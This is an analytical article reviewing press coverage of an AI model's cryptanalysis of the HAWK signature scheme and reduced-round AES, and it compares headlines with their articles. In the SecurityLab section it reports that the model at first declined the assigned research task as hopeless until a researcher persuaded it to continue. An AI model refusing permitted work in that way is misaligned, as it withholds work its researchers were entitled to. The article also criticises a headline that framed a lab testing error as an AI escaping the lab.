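The first reports missed HAWK's withdrawal because it happened so quickly. The Hacker News wrote that HAWK "remains a candidate" and that the public record did not show whether its standing would change. Later that day it added an update with the withdrawal and the team's reasons, but left the original sentences above it. Anyone who stopped reading before the update, or who copied the first version, got HAWK's status wrong.

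Other pages carried no correction. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* describes HAWK as a scheme under evaluation by NIST. On 3 August, five days after the withdrawal, the certificate company Sectigo introduced its podcast *Root Causes 648* (2026) by referring to "the third-round NIST PQC candidate HAWK". The abstract that Straznickas and Weis submitted to the Cryptology ePrint Archive the same day calls it "currently a third-round candidate", and Anthropic's post still listed it among the remaining candidates in late August. These errors understate the result by suggesting that HAWK survived.

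Ars Technica's *Mythos attack on 3rd-round PQC algorithm candidate puts it out of commission* (2026), published on 29 July, included HAWK's withdrawal from the start and reported that the flaw had "rendered it broken". The headline accurately describes what happened and refers to only one candidate. The reporter, Dan Goodin, added that the results broke nothing in use and that it was hard to know how much of Anthropic's account was "marketing hype".

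The article makes some mistakes. It places the announcement on Monday and the withdrawal on Tuesday, each a day too early. It calls the results incremental and says they moderately reduce the work of an attack, a description that fits the AES result better than the 67-million-fold reduction for HAWK-256. Goodin also writes that the systems tested were weakened versions, or "challenge instances", supplied by the specification writers, which is true of HAWK-256 but not of seven-round AES. Anthropic ran the HAWK attack only on the challenge version, but the mathematics also applies to HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024, which is why the HAWK team withdrew the whole scheme.

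## Which headlines said that encryption had been cracked?

Web searches covering the five weeks after the announcement found no headline as blunt as "AES cracked". The closest came from SecurityLab, a Russian security news site, which wrote on 30 July that the model had "accidentally" broken "a modern encryption system". Other outlets wrote that Claude had cracked post-quantum cryptography, or had found vulnerabilities in the algorithms that secure the internet. Most of them gave the limits of the results in the text, often within a sentence or two.

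"Encryption cracked" describes neither result accurately, because the AES attack works only on a weakened version of the cipher and HAWK is a signature scheme that nobody was using.

The sample is whatever the searches found. Most of the reports are in English, with one each in Russian, Chinese, Turkish and Romanian, so the sample can't support percentages or a ranking of different countries' press. Some of the reports also depend on each other, so counting each one would count the same reporting more than once. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) summarizes the report in The Hacker News and credits it. The security company Aviatrix, whose page has "cracks" in its web address, describes the HAWK attack in nearly the same words as The Hacker News.

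### A rule for sorting the reports

A report counts as alarming if its headline or first paragraph, read alone, would lead someone with no knowledge of cryptography to think that a method protecting data today had been broken. Accurate later paragraphs don't change that classification, because many people see only the headline in a search result or news feed. They do affect how careless a report was, so the table below also records where the attacks' limits first appear.

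Some headlines are hard to classify because they are true but don't indicate whether anyone uses the algorithms. On the day of the announcement, the technology site The Next Web published *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* (Constantin, 2026). Two days later, Forbes Romania published a report with almost the same headline, *Claude descoperă slăbiciuni matematice în doi algoritmi criptografici* (Pană, 2026), or "Claude discovers mathematical weaknesses in two cryptographic algorithms". Anthropic's own title, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, and the one-line description it supplied for search engines don't indicate whether the algorithms are in use either, so it would be harsh to call journalists alarmist for being as vague as the company. With headlines like these, the opening of the article has to settle the question.

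Constantin's full headline adds that "years of expert review missed" the flaws. That is fair for HAWK, which experts had examined for more than two years, but misleading for AES, because cryptographers had known how to attack seven rounds since 2000 and had missed only a faster method.

The Pakistani broadcaster ARY News took an alarming tone. Shah (2026), in *Claude Mythos Preview uncovers flaws in cryptographic security*, begins with weaknesses that researchers had "overlooked for years" and then explains that cryptography protects web traffic, emails and banking details. Shah calls HAWK a "prototype" in the fourth paragraph and mentions "shortened versions" of AES in the seventh, but waits until the tenth of eleven paragraphs to say that the papers do not imply that existing standards are vulnerable.

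In August, Live Science reported in a headline that "AI found a weakness in one of the world's most studied encryption systems" and asked "is your data under threat?" It correctly answered "No" in the line below, but the first half of the headline still presents the weakness as one in AES itself.

Human Progress's headline, *AI model finds new flaws in weakened encryption*, included the limit in only eight words. The excerpt below it, which appears to come from the New York Times, first describes new ways to attack the algorithms that keep bank transactions and state secrets safe, and only afterwards explains that researchers commonly test weaker versions. The mailing-list thread in which Callas commented had the subject line *Anthropic A.I. Model Finds Flaws in Tough-to-Crack Encryption Algorithms*, which looks like the newspaper's headline. If so, Human Progress added the word "weakened".

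### What the reports got wrong

The simplest error was to write "AES" without "reduced". SC Media did this in its headline, though its first sentence specifies seven-round AES-128. The automated summary in ThreatCluster's *AI Discovers Cryptographic Weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) went further and listed "critical vulnerabilities in HAWK and AES" as its first point. In software security, "critical" is the top severity rating and usually means administrators should install a fix at once. Two points later, the summary describes the AES attack as theoretical, with no effect on current production systems.

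The newsletter Roo wrote that one of the weaknesses "hits AES, the cipher your Wi-Fi and half the internet already run on". The next sentence begins "Neither breaks anything you use today". Both sentences are defensible, but they omit that the attack covers seven rounds out of ten, so a reader can't see how it could hit a cipher and leave everything that uses it unharmed.

In Turkey, Tamindir ran the headline *Gelişmiş Şifreleme Sistemleri İçin Tehlike Çanları Çalıyor* (2026), or "Alarm bells are ringing for advanced encryption systems". This is very close to the Turkish name for AES, *Gelişmiş Şifreleme Standardı*, so a knowledgeable reader might well think it means the real cipher. Tamindir's description for search engines correctly refers to a simplified version.

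The CyberSec Guru's *Claude AI Finds New Weaknesses in Post-Quantum Cryptography and AES* objects that headlines suggesting an AI had "cracked AES" overstate the result, but its own headline also names AES without qualification. The line beneath that headline does make clear that today's internet encryption is intact.

Some coverage made a different mistake about HAWK, treating it as something people already relied on. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor of AI incidents with machine-written summaries. One entry, OECD's *AI System 'Mythos' Uncovers Vulnerabilities in Encryption Standards, Raising Security Concerns*, groups AES and HAWK together as "widely used encryption standards". HAWK was neither widely used nor a standard, and it is not an encryption scheme. The entry does specify weakened versions, and it classes the event as a hazard, meaning a plausible future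 harm, because no harm had occurred. But it also combines the results with cyberattacks on the companies Hugging Face and Modal Labs, which had no part in Anthropic's research. A second entry, OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns*, describes the targets more accurately, as post-quantum candidates and reduced versions of AES, though it also mentions Bitcoin. Both pages carry a notice that they do not represent the OECD's official views.

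*Claude Mythos Breaks HAWK-256* (CryptoKatie, 2026), the opening post of a security forum thread, argued that the attack's running time of under four hours put it in "practical exploit" territory. That is correct for HAWK-256, the challenge version. But one reply says "We're ripping it out today", as if HAWK were part of a working system. The forum's origins are unclear, and that reply may not describe anything real. Anyone who took it at face value would have concluded that companies were rushing to remove a broken product.

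Several outlets reported the attack on HAWK as an attack on post-quantum cryptography as a whole. The Polish outlet Brandsit ran the headline *Claude Mythos discovers new attacks on post-quantum cryptography and AES*, though its first paragraph identifies HAWK as a candidate and HAWK-256 as a test variant. The generalisation was common, or at least predictable, enough that Wetmore wrote partly in reply to people who might see the episode "as a warning sign for post-quantum cryptography". The headline is a natural abbreviation, since HAWK belongs to the field, but it suggests that the methods NIST has already adopted are in trouble, and the July attack doesn't work on those.

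The site PBX Science was more exact on this point. The cryptography company zkSecurity listed the site's article under the headline "AI Cracks a Post-Quantum Cipher Reviewed for Two Years". The headline is right to mention only one scheme, and "cracks" is a fair word for what happened to HAWK, but HAWK is not a cipher. It continues "Then a Lab Error Exposes Real Companies". According to zkSecurity's note, this refers to a mistake that let tests contact real companies. The mistake played no part in either attack. The word "then" makes the two events read as one story in which an AI breaks a code and escapes from the laboratory.

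Finally, some writers mixed up the two attacks. TweakTown's headline, *Claude AI cracks post-quantum security test in under four hours*, is reasonable, since HAWK-256 is a kind of test. However, four hours is how long the finished attack takes to run, and finding it took about 60 hours. The summary beneath the headline refers to a "seven-round HAWK-256 test", which doesn't exist, because the seven rounds belong to AES. The confusion matters because only the attack on HAWK-256 can be carried out. Green wrote in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026) that the two were "very different in quality".

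The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn made several of these errors in *60小时击穿后量子密码*, and the German AI news site The Decoder made a subtler one in *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*. The table lists both with the other news reports, starting with the most clearly alarmist. The last column gives the first place where the outlet stated a limit in terms a general reader could follow.

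| Outlet | Country | Date in 2026 | Headline, translated where necessary | What it claims or implies | Where the limits first appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antipov, SecurityLab | Russia | 30 July | "accidentally broke a modern encryption system" | Encryption in use has been broken | First sentence |
| 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) | China | About 29 July | "Piercing post-quantum cryptography in 60 hours" | All post-quantum cryptography has fallen | Fifth paragraph for HAWK, sixth for AES |
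| The Hacker News | India | 29 July | "claude ai just cracked post quantum" (words in the web address) | All post-quantum cryptography has fallen | Third paragraph |
| Tamindir | Turkey | About 29 July | "Alarm bells are ringing for advanced encryption systems" | Strong encryption is in danger | Description for search engines |
| The Decoder | Germany | July or August | "vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms that secure the internet" | Both algorithms are in use | Key points above the text |
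| OECD | International | July or August | "Vulnerabilities in Encryption Standards" | Both algorithms are standards | First sentence |
| Shah, ARY News | Pakistan | 30 July | "flaws in cryptographic security" | Digital security in general is flawed | Fourth paragraph for HAWK, tenth for existing standards |
| Brandsit | Poland | 29 July or later | "new attacks on post-quantum cryptography and AES" | A whole field and the full cipher are affected | First paragraph, for HAWK |
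| SC Media | United States | 29 July | "cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES" | The full cipher is affected | Second paragraph |
| Live Science | United States | August | "is your data under threat?" | Leaves the danger open | Line below the headline |
| TweakTown | Australia | July or August | "cracks post-quantum security test" | A test has fallen | Line below the headline |
| Constantin, The Next Web | Netherlands | 28 July | "mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms" | Leaves open whether they are in use | Summary |
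| Pană, Forbes Romania | Romania | 30 July | "mathematical weaknesses in two cryptographic algorithms" | Leaves open whether they are in use | Web address, which mentions a NIST candidate |

### Four headlines against their articles

SecurityLab's headline is the most inaccurate in the sample. In full, the headline of *Claude Mythos Preview отказался работать по скрипту* (Antipov, 2026) states that the model "refused to work to the script and accidentally broke a modern encryption system". The Russian verb for "broke", *взломал*, is also the ordinary word for hacking into something. The first half of the article contradicts the headline three times. The first sentence describes a new attack on a simplified version of a common algorithm, the second reports no direct threat to banking systems or secure communications, and the third paragraph repeats that the flaw does not affect the version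 of AES in use.

Antipov's own account also contradicts the word "accidentally", because it describes a deliberate search. In that account, the model at first declined the task because it judged an improvement impossible, then worked on the problem for about a week after further instructions.

The claim that the model "refused to work to the script" has slightly more support, since The Hacker News and The Decoder also wrote that it initially refused. But the output that The Decoder quotes is closer to a discouraging progress report: "If you want a different outcome, the target has to change". The model found the attack after a researcher had persuaded it to keep to the assignment, whereas SecurityLab's headline suggests that it stumbled on a break because it disobeyed its instructions.

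The article also has smaller faults. Antipov gives the speed-up as 200 to 1,000 times, the same overstatement as the New York Times report he links to. According to the line under the headline, machines have learned to "generate new vulnerabilities", but the model discovered a property that AES had always had. SecurityLab links to a Spanish edition of the story, so the account was available well beyond Russia.

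The Wallstreetcn article, by contrast, is misleading at the start and careful in the middle. Its headline translates as "Piercing post-quantum cryptography in 60 hours: the moment AI rewrote cryptography alone". The first paragraph gives 60 hours as the time for both attacks, but that was the time for HAWK alone. It also applies the drop from 2^64 to 2^38 to HAWK in general, when those figures are for the challenge version.

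The paragraph then turns to the thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities that the model had found, which the writer calls even more shocking. These are flaws unknown to the people who maintain the software, and the examples include one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Mythos found them during earlier work on software, but someone who read only the opening could easily think that a single 60-hour session had defeated post-quantum cryptography, sped up an attack on AES and uncovered thousands of ways into working computers.

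Further down, the same article explains the results better than many shorter ones. In the fifth paragraph, the writer explains that HAWK-256 is a small version for research and that the larger versions remain impractical to attack. In the sixth, the writer points out that the AES attack is on a reduced number of rounds, and calls the number of chosen plaintexts completely infeasible. A reader who got that far would be well informed, but would first have read a headline and several paragraphs that suggest the opposite.

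The Hacker News article was more careful than its web address, which contains the words "just cracked post quantum". Websites usually generate addresses from headlines, so the phrase was probably in the original headline. "Cracked" is justified for HAWK-256, but "post quantum" is far too broad. The article's opening sentence specifies "HAWK-256" and "seven-round AES-128", which makes the limits of the results clear to cryptographers but not to most other readers. Two paragraphs later, it states plainly that neither result affects production systems, and further on it warns that the practical result is "narrower than the names HAWK and AES might imply".

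The Decoder's headline is the hardest of the four to judge. It refers to vulnerabilities in algorithms "that secure the internet", and the first paragraph to algorithms that "underpin digital security". Of the two, only AES does this, and only in its full version. Most readers take a vulnerability in something to be a way of exploiting it, and there is none here. Among specialists, The Decoder could fairly reply that cryptographers attack seven rounds to learn about the design of the full cipher, so a weakness there is in some sense a finding about the algorithm everyone uses. The key points above the article also soften the effect by mentioning the reduced version of AES and the lack of immediate impact. By the rule used here, the report only just counts as alarming.

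### Corrections

No outlet in the sample appears to have corrected or withdrawn an alarming headline. The time stamps stored in some of the pages support this. Forbes Romania last modified its report 25 seconds after publishing it, and SC Media did so after five seconds. The pages from The Next Web and ARY News give identical times for publication and last modification. ARY News had two versions of its headline only because the one it supplied to search engines leaves out the word "mathematical", an omission that makes the flaws sound a little more general.

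The only substantial update was The Hacker News's note of 29 July reporting HAWK's withdrawal, and it left "cracked" in the article's web address. SC Media had published its summary at 11.31 that morning, New York time, saying that HAWK "remains a candidate", and did not update it to reflect the withdrawal. Antipov was still describing HAWK as a possible future standard the next day. Readers of both got a headline that exaggerated the attacks and a text that understated the only real damage, which was to HAWK.

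## Which reports said that passwords, accounts and deployed systems were unaffected?

Most of the reports in the sample said that passwords, accounts and deployed systems were unaffected, usually in the lines below the headline or in the first two paragraphs. Live Science was the most direct, writing that the findings "don't put anyone's passwords or bank accounts at immediate risk". The New York Times gave a similar assurance about banking and communications, in a passage that Slashdot's *Anthropic AI Model Finds Flaws in Tough-to-Crack Encryption Algorithms* quotes at length. Many other outlets wrote only that the results did not affect "production systems", software engineers' term for systems in real use. Readers outside the industry might not realise that this includes their bank's website. *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos puts cryptography to the test*, in Lebanon's L’Orient Today, uses the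 plainer phrase "systems currently in use".

Few outlets mentioned the attacks' limits in the headline. eSecurity Planet's headline included "Reduced-Round AES", a term only a specialist would understand, but the line below it states that "production encryption systems remain unaffected". CyberScoop's *Here’s what Anthropic found when it turned Mythos loose on encryption algorithms* and The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* have headlines that could worry a reader, but both articles state the limits by the second paragraph. *Claude Mythos Shows AI Can Outpace Human Cryptography Research* (Paganini, 2026) does so in the first.

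The table below has the same columns as the earlier table of alarming headlines. It leaves out Live Science, The Next Web, SC Media and Forbes Romania, which that table covers.

| Outlet | Country | Date in 2026 | Headline | What it claims or implies | Where the limits first appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eSecurity Planet | United States | 31 July | "New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES" | A research version of AES is weaker | Headline, then the line below it |
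| Human Progress | United States | 28 July or later | "new flaws in weakened encryption" | Only weakened encryption has new flaws | Headline |
| The Quantum Insider | Not stated | July or August | "New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms" | Leaves open whether they are in use | Key points above the text |
| L’Orient Today | Lebanon | About 29 July | "puts cryptography to the test" | Cryptography is under examination | Summary ("theoretical") |
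| New York Times, quoted by Slashdot | United States | 28 July | "Flaws in Tough-to-Crack Encryption Algorithms" | Strong encryption has flaws | First sentence |
| Paganini, Security Affairs | Italy | 29 July | "AI Can Outpace Human Cryptography Research" | AI is overtaking researchers | First paragraph |
| CyberScoop | United States | About 28 July | "turned Mythos loose on encryption algorithms" | Leaves the outcome open | Second paragraph |

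One search each for Reuters, AFP and the BBC found no report from July, which is weak evidence that they ignored the story. The searches did not cover the Financial Times, Bloomberg or the large newspapers outside the English-speaking world.

The short description that each site supplies for search results and shared links also affected what people saw. The description for Constantin's article in The Next Web included the sentence "No production systems are affected". The one for Pană's almost identically titled article in Forbes Romania only repeats the headline and invites people to read the latest news. SC Media used its description for the most alarming fact, that the attack on HAWK recovers a key in under four hours, and mentioned the limits only in the article.

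### The New York Times report

The New York Times put the most important limit in its first sentence, which places the flaws in a "weakened version" of an encryption standard "that is in pervasive use". But a hurried reader could think that the weakened version is in pervasive use. Live Science's opening paragraph has the same ambiguity.

The next sentence, about bank transactions and state secrets, doesn't mention weakening. But the report later clarifies that the flaws do not concern a standard in use, so banking and communication systems "are not subject to immediate potential intrusions from A.I."

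People who read only an excerpt could miss either the reassurance about banking or the sentence about bank transactions and state secrets. Slashdot's excerpt included the reassurance but not the sentence. Human Progress reprinted the sentence and cut the reassurance, although it kept a later remark that "the immediate ramifications are minimal".

Just after reassuring readers about banks, the Times wrote that Anthropic's technology had "cracked a watered-down version" of AES. The attack on that version, seven-round AES, needs too much data for anyone to read messages encrypted with it, though most people would take "cracked" to mean that somebody now can. The word also suggests that this version had been intact until July. The Times was more accurate further on, when it described an attack faster than any that human researchers had managed. But the passages that Slashdot and Human Progress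 reprinted don't mention the number of rounds or the 2^105 chosen plaintexts the attack needs, so their readers couldn't tell how much weaker this version was, or that nobody can read messages encrypted with it either.

The Times also said that attacks on a weakened cipher help to show whether "more powerful computers could someday crack the actual standards". That is slightly off, since researchers remove rounds mainly to find out whether better methods might one day work against the full cipher. The article then makes a much better comparison, which a reader with no technical background could follow, to solving a simpler maths problem in the hope of finding patterns that apply to a harder one.

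### Gerstell's warning

The only outside expert in the reprinted passages is Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking agency. He is a lawyer, though he helped write a report on cryptology in 2022. He asked, "are we really comfortable that two years from now strong encryption won't be threatened?" He accepted mathematicians' view that current computers shouldn't be able to break strong encryption in any meaningful time. But he did not think the abilities of future models in the medium term, before quantum computers or quantum-proof cryptography arrive, "should be dismissed as trivial".

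Gerstell asked whether anyone could comfortably rule out a threat from models that did not yet exist, which is more cautious than forecasting that encryption will fall within two years. The Times called the immediate consequences minimal and the long-term ones potentially significant.

The phrase "strong encryption" is unclear because it could mean AES, the public-key methods that post-quantum schemes are meant to replace, or both. Since the article is mostly about AES, many readers would assume he meant AES. The July result gives little reason to worry about AES within two years, because the attack still reaches only seven rounds.

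His question soon looked well judged for public-key methods. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that both had found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet", though not an immediate threat (Anthropic, 2026). The statement doesn't name the methods, but it recommends a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which would not fix a flaw in AES.

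### How the reports explained a weakened cipher

CyberScoop probably has the best short explanation of what a round is and why researchers attack a cipher with some of its rounds missing. In one sentence, Greg Otto, its editor-in-chief, wrote that real encryption scrambles data through "10 sequential layers", or rounds, and that researchers study a seven-round version "to measure security margins".

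Live Science and eSecurity Planet also reported that the attack works on seven of the cipher's ten rounds. eSecurity Planet added that the result doesn't let attackers decrypt data protected by the version of AES that people use. Without that explanation, readers have to work out for themselves whether seven rounds out of ten is close enough to matter.

These articles also made clear that the model had improved an older attack. Live Science wrote that "the best-known attack" had become faster, and eSecurity Planet referred to an "existing line of attack". Both descriptions are much more accurate than "cracked".

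Before July, the best attack on seven rounds of AES took about a billion billion times as many steps as the best attack on six. None of the reports that mentioned the rounds explained how steeply the difficulty rises with each one, and a reader who knows only that the attack covers seven rounds of ten could conclude that AES is 70 per cent broken. A sentence about this increase in difficulty would have reassured people more than another statement that production systems were safe.

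The Quantum Insider gave the amount of data the attack needs as 2^105 chosen plaintexts and added that researchers use such scenarios for academic analysis. This is correct, but the number means little to readers who don't work with powers of two. CyberScoop described it as "over 400 octillion messages", which is about a hundred times too low. The correct figure is roughly 40,000 octillion. The attack would be impractical even at the smaller number, since a billion machines each encrypting a billion messages a second would need about 13,000 years to reach it.

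For HAWK, the reports only had to explain that nobody was using it. The Quantum Insider wrote that HAWK "has not been standardized or deployed". Forkast called it a "pre-standardization candidate", which is accurate but leaves the reader to infer that no product relied on it. Live Science wrote that researchers were still examining HAWK "before its widespread deployment", which could suggest that some people had already begun using it.

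L'Orient Today reported "theoretical vulnerabilities" in two algorithms, a description that fits AES better than HAWK. Anthropic's researchers had recovered keys with the HAWK attack, but it was harmless because nobody relied on HAWK.

### Whom the reporters asked

Live Science did the most to get outside opinions, including one from Thomas Espitau, head of research at the post-quantum security company PQShield, who has published research on HAWK. He called the HAWK attack one of the most significant cryptanalytic results of the year, perhaps the most significant. He also pointed out that candidate schemes exist so that researchers can attack them before anyone deploys them. Together, his remarks make clear that a result can be important to cryptographers without putting users in danger.

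Roberta Faux, head of cryptography at the quantum encryption company Arqit, gave the plainest advice in any of the reports: "There is nothing you need to change." Arqit sells protection against future attacks, and such companies would usually gain more from alarm than from calm, so her advice carries some extra weight.

Faux was also sceptical that AI had outsmarted the experts. By her estimate, "maybe a few dozen people on the planet" seriously examine any one post-quantum candidate, so beating two years of review mostly shows how little review there was. She was more interested in the possibility that a model might apply roughly expert-level analysis to several thousand ciphers that nobody had found time to study. Her estimate is useful context for The Next Web's headline about what expert review had missed, and for Paganini's claim that both results show AI working at a level that "two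 years of human expert review failed to achieve". The two years apply only to HAWK.

CyberScoop's outside expert was Ellen Boehm, a senior vice-president at Keyfactor, which sells tools for managing digital identities and cryptography. She said the research proved that NIST's evaluation process was working, and advised organisations to find out where they use cryptography and prepare for post-quantum methods. The advice is sensible, but Keyfactor has a commercial interest in it. Boehm doesn't assess either attack in the article, so it includes no outside check on the mathematics.

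The Times relied on Anthropic for that check. In the passages that Slashdot quotes, it cites the company as saying that HAWK's designers had validated one attack and that independent cryptographers had reviewed the other. Gerstell commented on where the technology might lead.

eSecurity Planet and The Quantum Insider named no outside expert at all. The Quantum Insider was at least open about this, with "Anthropic Says" in the headline and "according to the company" throughout. Independent comment was available by then, free of charge. Green (2026), in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*, had published more than 2,000 words on the day after the announcement. He is a professor of cryptography at Johns Hopkins University, and eSecurity Planet's article came out two days after his.

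These outlets relied on Anthropic and still reported safety correctly, because the company had described the attacks' limits accurately. But that reliance hurt their coverage of HAWK. Two days after HAWK was withdrawn, eSecurity Planet still described it as under evaluation. Its article seems to draw on an updated version of Anthropic's post, because it lists TU Berlin among the partners in CryptanalysisBench, where CyberScoop and The Quantum Insider list the University of Haifa. Orr Dunkelman works at both, and Anthropic had changed an academic affiliation in the post on 29 July. If that was the change, the writer had the latest version of the post but would have had to check NIST's mailing list to learn of the withdrawal, which the post didn't mention.

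### Safe now and safe later

The better reports distinguished between whether the July results endangered anything in use and whether later models might. L'Orient Today wrote that the findings posed no threat to current systems but suggested that AI was becoming able to contribute to cryptographic research. CyberScoop gave the second question more space. Near the end of the article, Otto quoted Anthropic's suggestion that researchers should consider how to react if a model found flaws whose exploitation would have "an immediate real-world impact". He noted that the company had not settled the matter.

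Some of the reassurance went beyond the evidence. CyberScoop wrote that, as Anthropic had pointed out, "real-world systems remain completely safe", but Anthropic had claimed only that neither result had a practical impact on today's systems. Attacks on a weakened cipher and an unused signature scheme could not show that other systems were secure, and Anthropic's earlier work with Mythos had found flaws in software that people were using.

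eSecurity Planet made a broader claim too, but worded it more carefully. It wrote that there was "no evidence that current AI models can break" the encryption that people rely on when they bank, send messages or browse the web. That was a fair summary of what the public knew in July, although the December statement has since made it out of date as a description of what the most capable models can find. Paganini's narrower sentence, "Neither result breaks any production system today", is still true because it covers only the two results.

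Other errors were minor and would not have led a reader to think that a bank account was in danger. The Next Web dated the announcement to Monday instead of Tuesday, as Ars Technica did. CyberScoop wrote that the new method had eliminated table lookups, when it had only made them far less frequent. The Quantum Insider described the attack on HAWK as halving its "security margin" by reducing its "effective key size", which confuses the length of a key with the work needed to break it.

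When OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their new findings in December, CyberScoop put the reassurance in its headline, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026). The headline attributed the reassurance to the companies and kept the word "immediate". CyberScoop's July headline had contained no reassurance.

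## Were banks and blockchains at risk?

Neither July result put a bank account or a cryptocurrency wallet at risk. Banks use AES with all its rounds, Bitcoin payments don't depend on AES, and nobody had deployed HAWK. The separate weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed on 5 December, however, do affect cryptography in use.

Most of the cryptocurrency press asked whether coins were safe, or predicted trouble later, but did not claim that anything had broken. The clearest claim that banks were already in danger came from a company that sells network security.

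### The vendor's warning

Aviatrix wrote that the faster attack on seven-round AES "exposes critical vulnerabilities in banking encryption standards". This contradicts Anthropic's announcement, which had said that the attack does not break the full cipher and that no production software has to change. A bank that used only seven rounds would not be following the AES standard. Aviatrix also wrote, in the summary at the top of the same page, that "full-strength AES-128 remains secure".

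The page also describes an intrusion that never happened, in which an attacker exploits HAWK-256, gains higher privileges, moves from system to system and steals data with the compromised keys. Nobody was protecting data with HAWK-256, and the page gives the estimated downtime and loss as "N/A". Security companies often describe real intrusions in these stages, so a person or program probably filled in a standard template without checking whether it fitted. But the page also lists real rules that banks must follow, including the payment card industry's security standard, so a compliance officer could easily mistake it for a report of an actual attack.

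Aviatrix then recommends its own products, which it expects would limit the attacker's movements. One recommendation is to encrypt network traffic, which in practice almost certainly means using AES. Besides this alarming page, Aviatrix published a second one on the same announcement, where it correctly states that the findings "do not impact current software".

### What the cryptocurrency press wrote

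On 29 July the cryptocurrency publication Brave New Coin ran *Mythos Weakened a Post-Quantum Cipher for $100,000* (Chen, 2026). Chen asks "Are your Bitcoins safe?" and answers a few paragraphs later that neither result "breaks anything you use". Chen is more interested in the price, because few people are willing to spend years attacking ciphers, and a model that produces an attack for $100,000 could remove that limit on supply. This is a reasonable concern for anyone with money in cryptocurrency. The introduction wrongly says the AES attack that Mythos improved is 25 years old, which is the age of the cipher; the attack dates from 2013.

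The newsletter Cryptopolitan also said the problem was how the model found the flaw, "not the break itself". It was slightly too reassuring when it called HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024 "unaffected" in the same sentence that gave their reduced security figures. Cryptometer, another cryptocurrency site, wrote that the discovery had renewed discussion of whether Bitcoin should prepare faster for more capable AI.

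CoinDesk's *Bitcoin's quantum plan assumes some algorithms break* (2026) was the most useful of these reports, but it had the most misleading headline. The rest of the headline reads "AI just weakened one in 60 hours", and most readers would conclude that AI had weakened an algorithm in Bitcoin's plan. The article says that HAWK "is not one of the schemes bitcoin would migrate to" and that nothing in the research currently affects bitcoin or ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain.

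CoinDesk also introduced HAWK as a proposed replacement for the signatures that protect online banking and web payments. That was a defensible description of what a future standard might do, but it brought banks into a story about a scheme that no bank was using. The article, published on 30 July, still described HAWK as under review, although its designers had withdrawn it the day before.

The machine-written entry in the OECD monitor has a gloomier conclusion, based on the same facts. It says that "no blockchain or wallet was broken", but its argument is that because a quantum-resistant scheme was weakened, quantum computers and AI together might one day break Bitcoin's cryptography. This doesn't follow, because Bitcoin does not use HAWK, and a large quantum computer would threaten Bitcoin's present signatures whether or not HAWK had been weakened.

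### Which methods do which job

Banks mainly use AES to encrypt stored data and traffic between their computers and their customers. They use other algorithms for signatures and key exchange. In key exchange, a customer's browser normally agrees on a new key with the bank for each session, so an attacker would have to collect the 2^105 chosen plaintexts within one session. The attack also works on only seven rounds of AES, while the full cipher has at least ten.

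Bitcoin's ledger, by contrast, is public. As an article on cryptonewz explains, anyone can read every transaction, amount and address, and "nothing is encrypted". An attack on encryption therefore wouldn't let anyone spend another person's coins. A thief would need a signature that the network accepts, and producing one normally requires the owner's secret key.

According to the Bitcoin research group Chaincode Labs, Bitcoin signs with the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA) and, since 2021, also with Schnorr signatures. Both depend on elliptic curves, whereas HAWK depends on lattices. Bitcoin also relies on hash functions, which turn data of any length into a short fingerprint. A user's proposal to Bitcoin's developers, *Anticipation quantum attack ; post quantum security*, lists SHA-256 for mining (adding new blocks to the ledger) and RIPEMD-160 for addresses.

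Ethereum is similar in this respect. Project Eleven's *Quantum Attack Vectors in Ethereum* (2025) lists ECDSA for user accounts, BLS (also an elliptic-curve scheme) for the validators who confirm transactions, and the hash function Keccak-256.

| User | Job | Main methods | Effect of the July results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | Encrypting stored data and connections | Full AES | None, since the attack covers only seven rounds |
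| Banks | Signatures and key exchange | RSA, elliptic curves and newer post-quantum methods | None |
| Bitcoin | Authorising payments | ECDSA and Schnorr | None |
| Bitcoin | Mining | SHA-256 | None |
| Ethereum | Accounts and validators | ECDSA and BLS | None |
| Ethereum | Addresses and data structures | Keccak-256 | None |
| Cryptocurrency wallets | Encrypting wallet files | Full AES | None |
| Some privacy and scaling systems | Hashing inside proofs | Poseidon | A gain of less than ten times for attackers |

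AES matters to ordinary holders of cryptocurrency only because, as CoinDesk notes, the industry uses it to encrypt wallet files. Bitcoin Core, the main Bitcoin software, uses the version with a 256-bit key, which the July attack does not affect. A thief who copied a wallet file would have a small amount of encrypted data and no way to request more, so guessing the owner's password would be a far better approach than attacking the cipher.

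### What blockchains lost with HAWK

The blockchain angle was partly true. Blockchains do need new signatures, and HAWK would have suited them unusually well. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* reports that future quantum computers may break elliptic-curve cryptography with fewer resources than people had thought, and urges blockchains to move to post-quantum methods.

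Such a move takes a long time, because a blockchain's users have to agree on the change and then transfer their coins. Chaincode Labs proposes two tracks for Bitcoin, emergency measures that would take about two years and a full transition that would take about seven. A seven-year transition starting now would end in 2033, while Google's timeline for post-quantum security runs to 2029.

Signature size is the main difficulty in moving blockchains to post-quantum signatures. Each payment carries at least one signature, and thousands of computers around the world store and check them all. A Schnorr signature takes up 64 bytes. ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of the main post-quantum standard, needs 2,420 bytes, so each block would hold far fewer payments. HAWK-512 signatures needed only 555 bytes.

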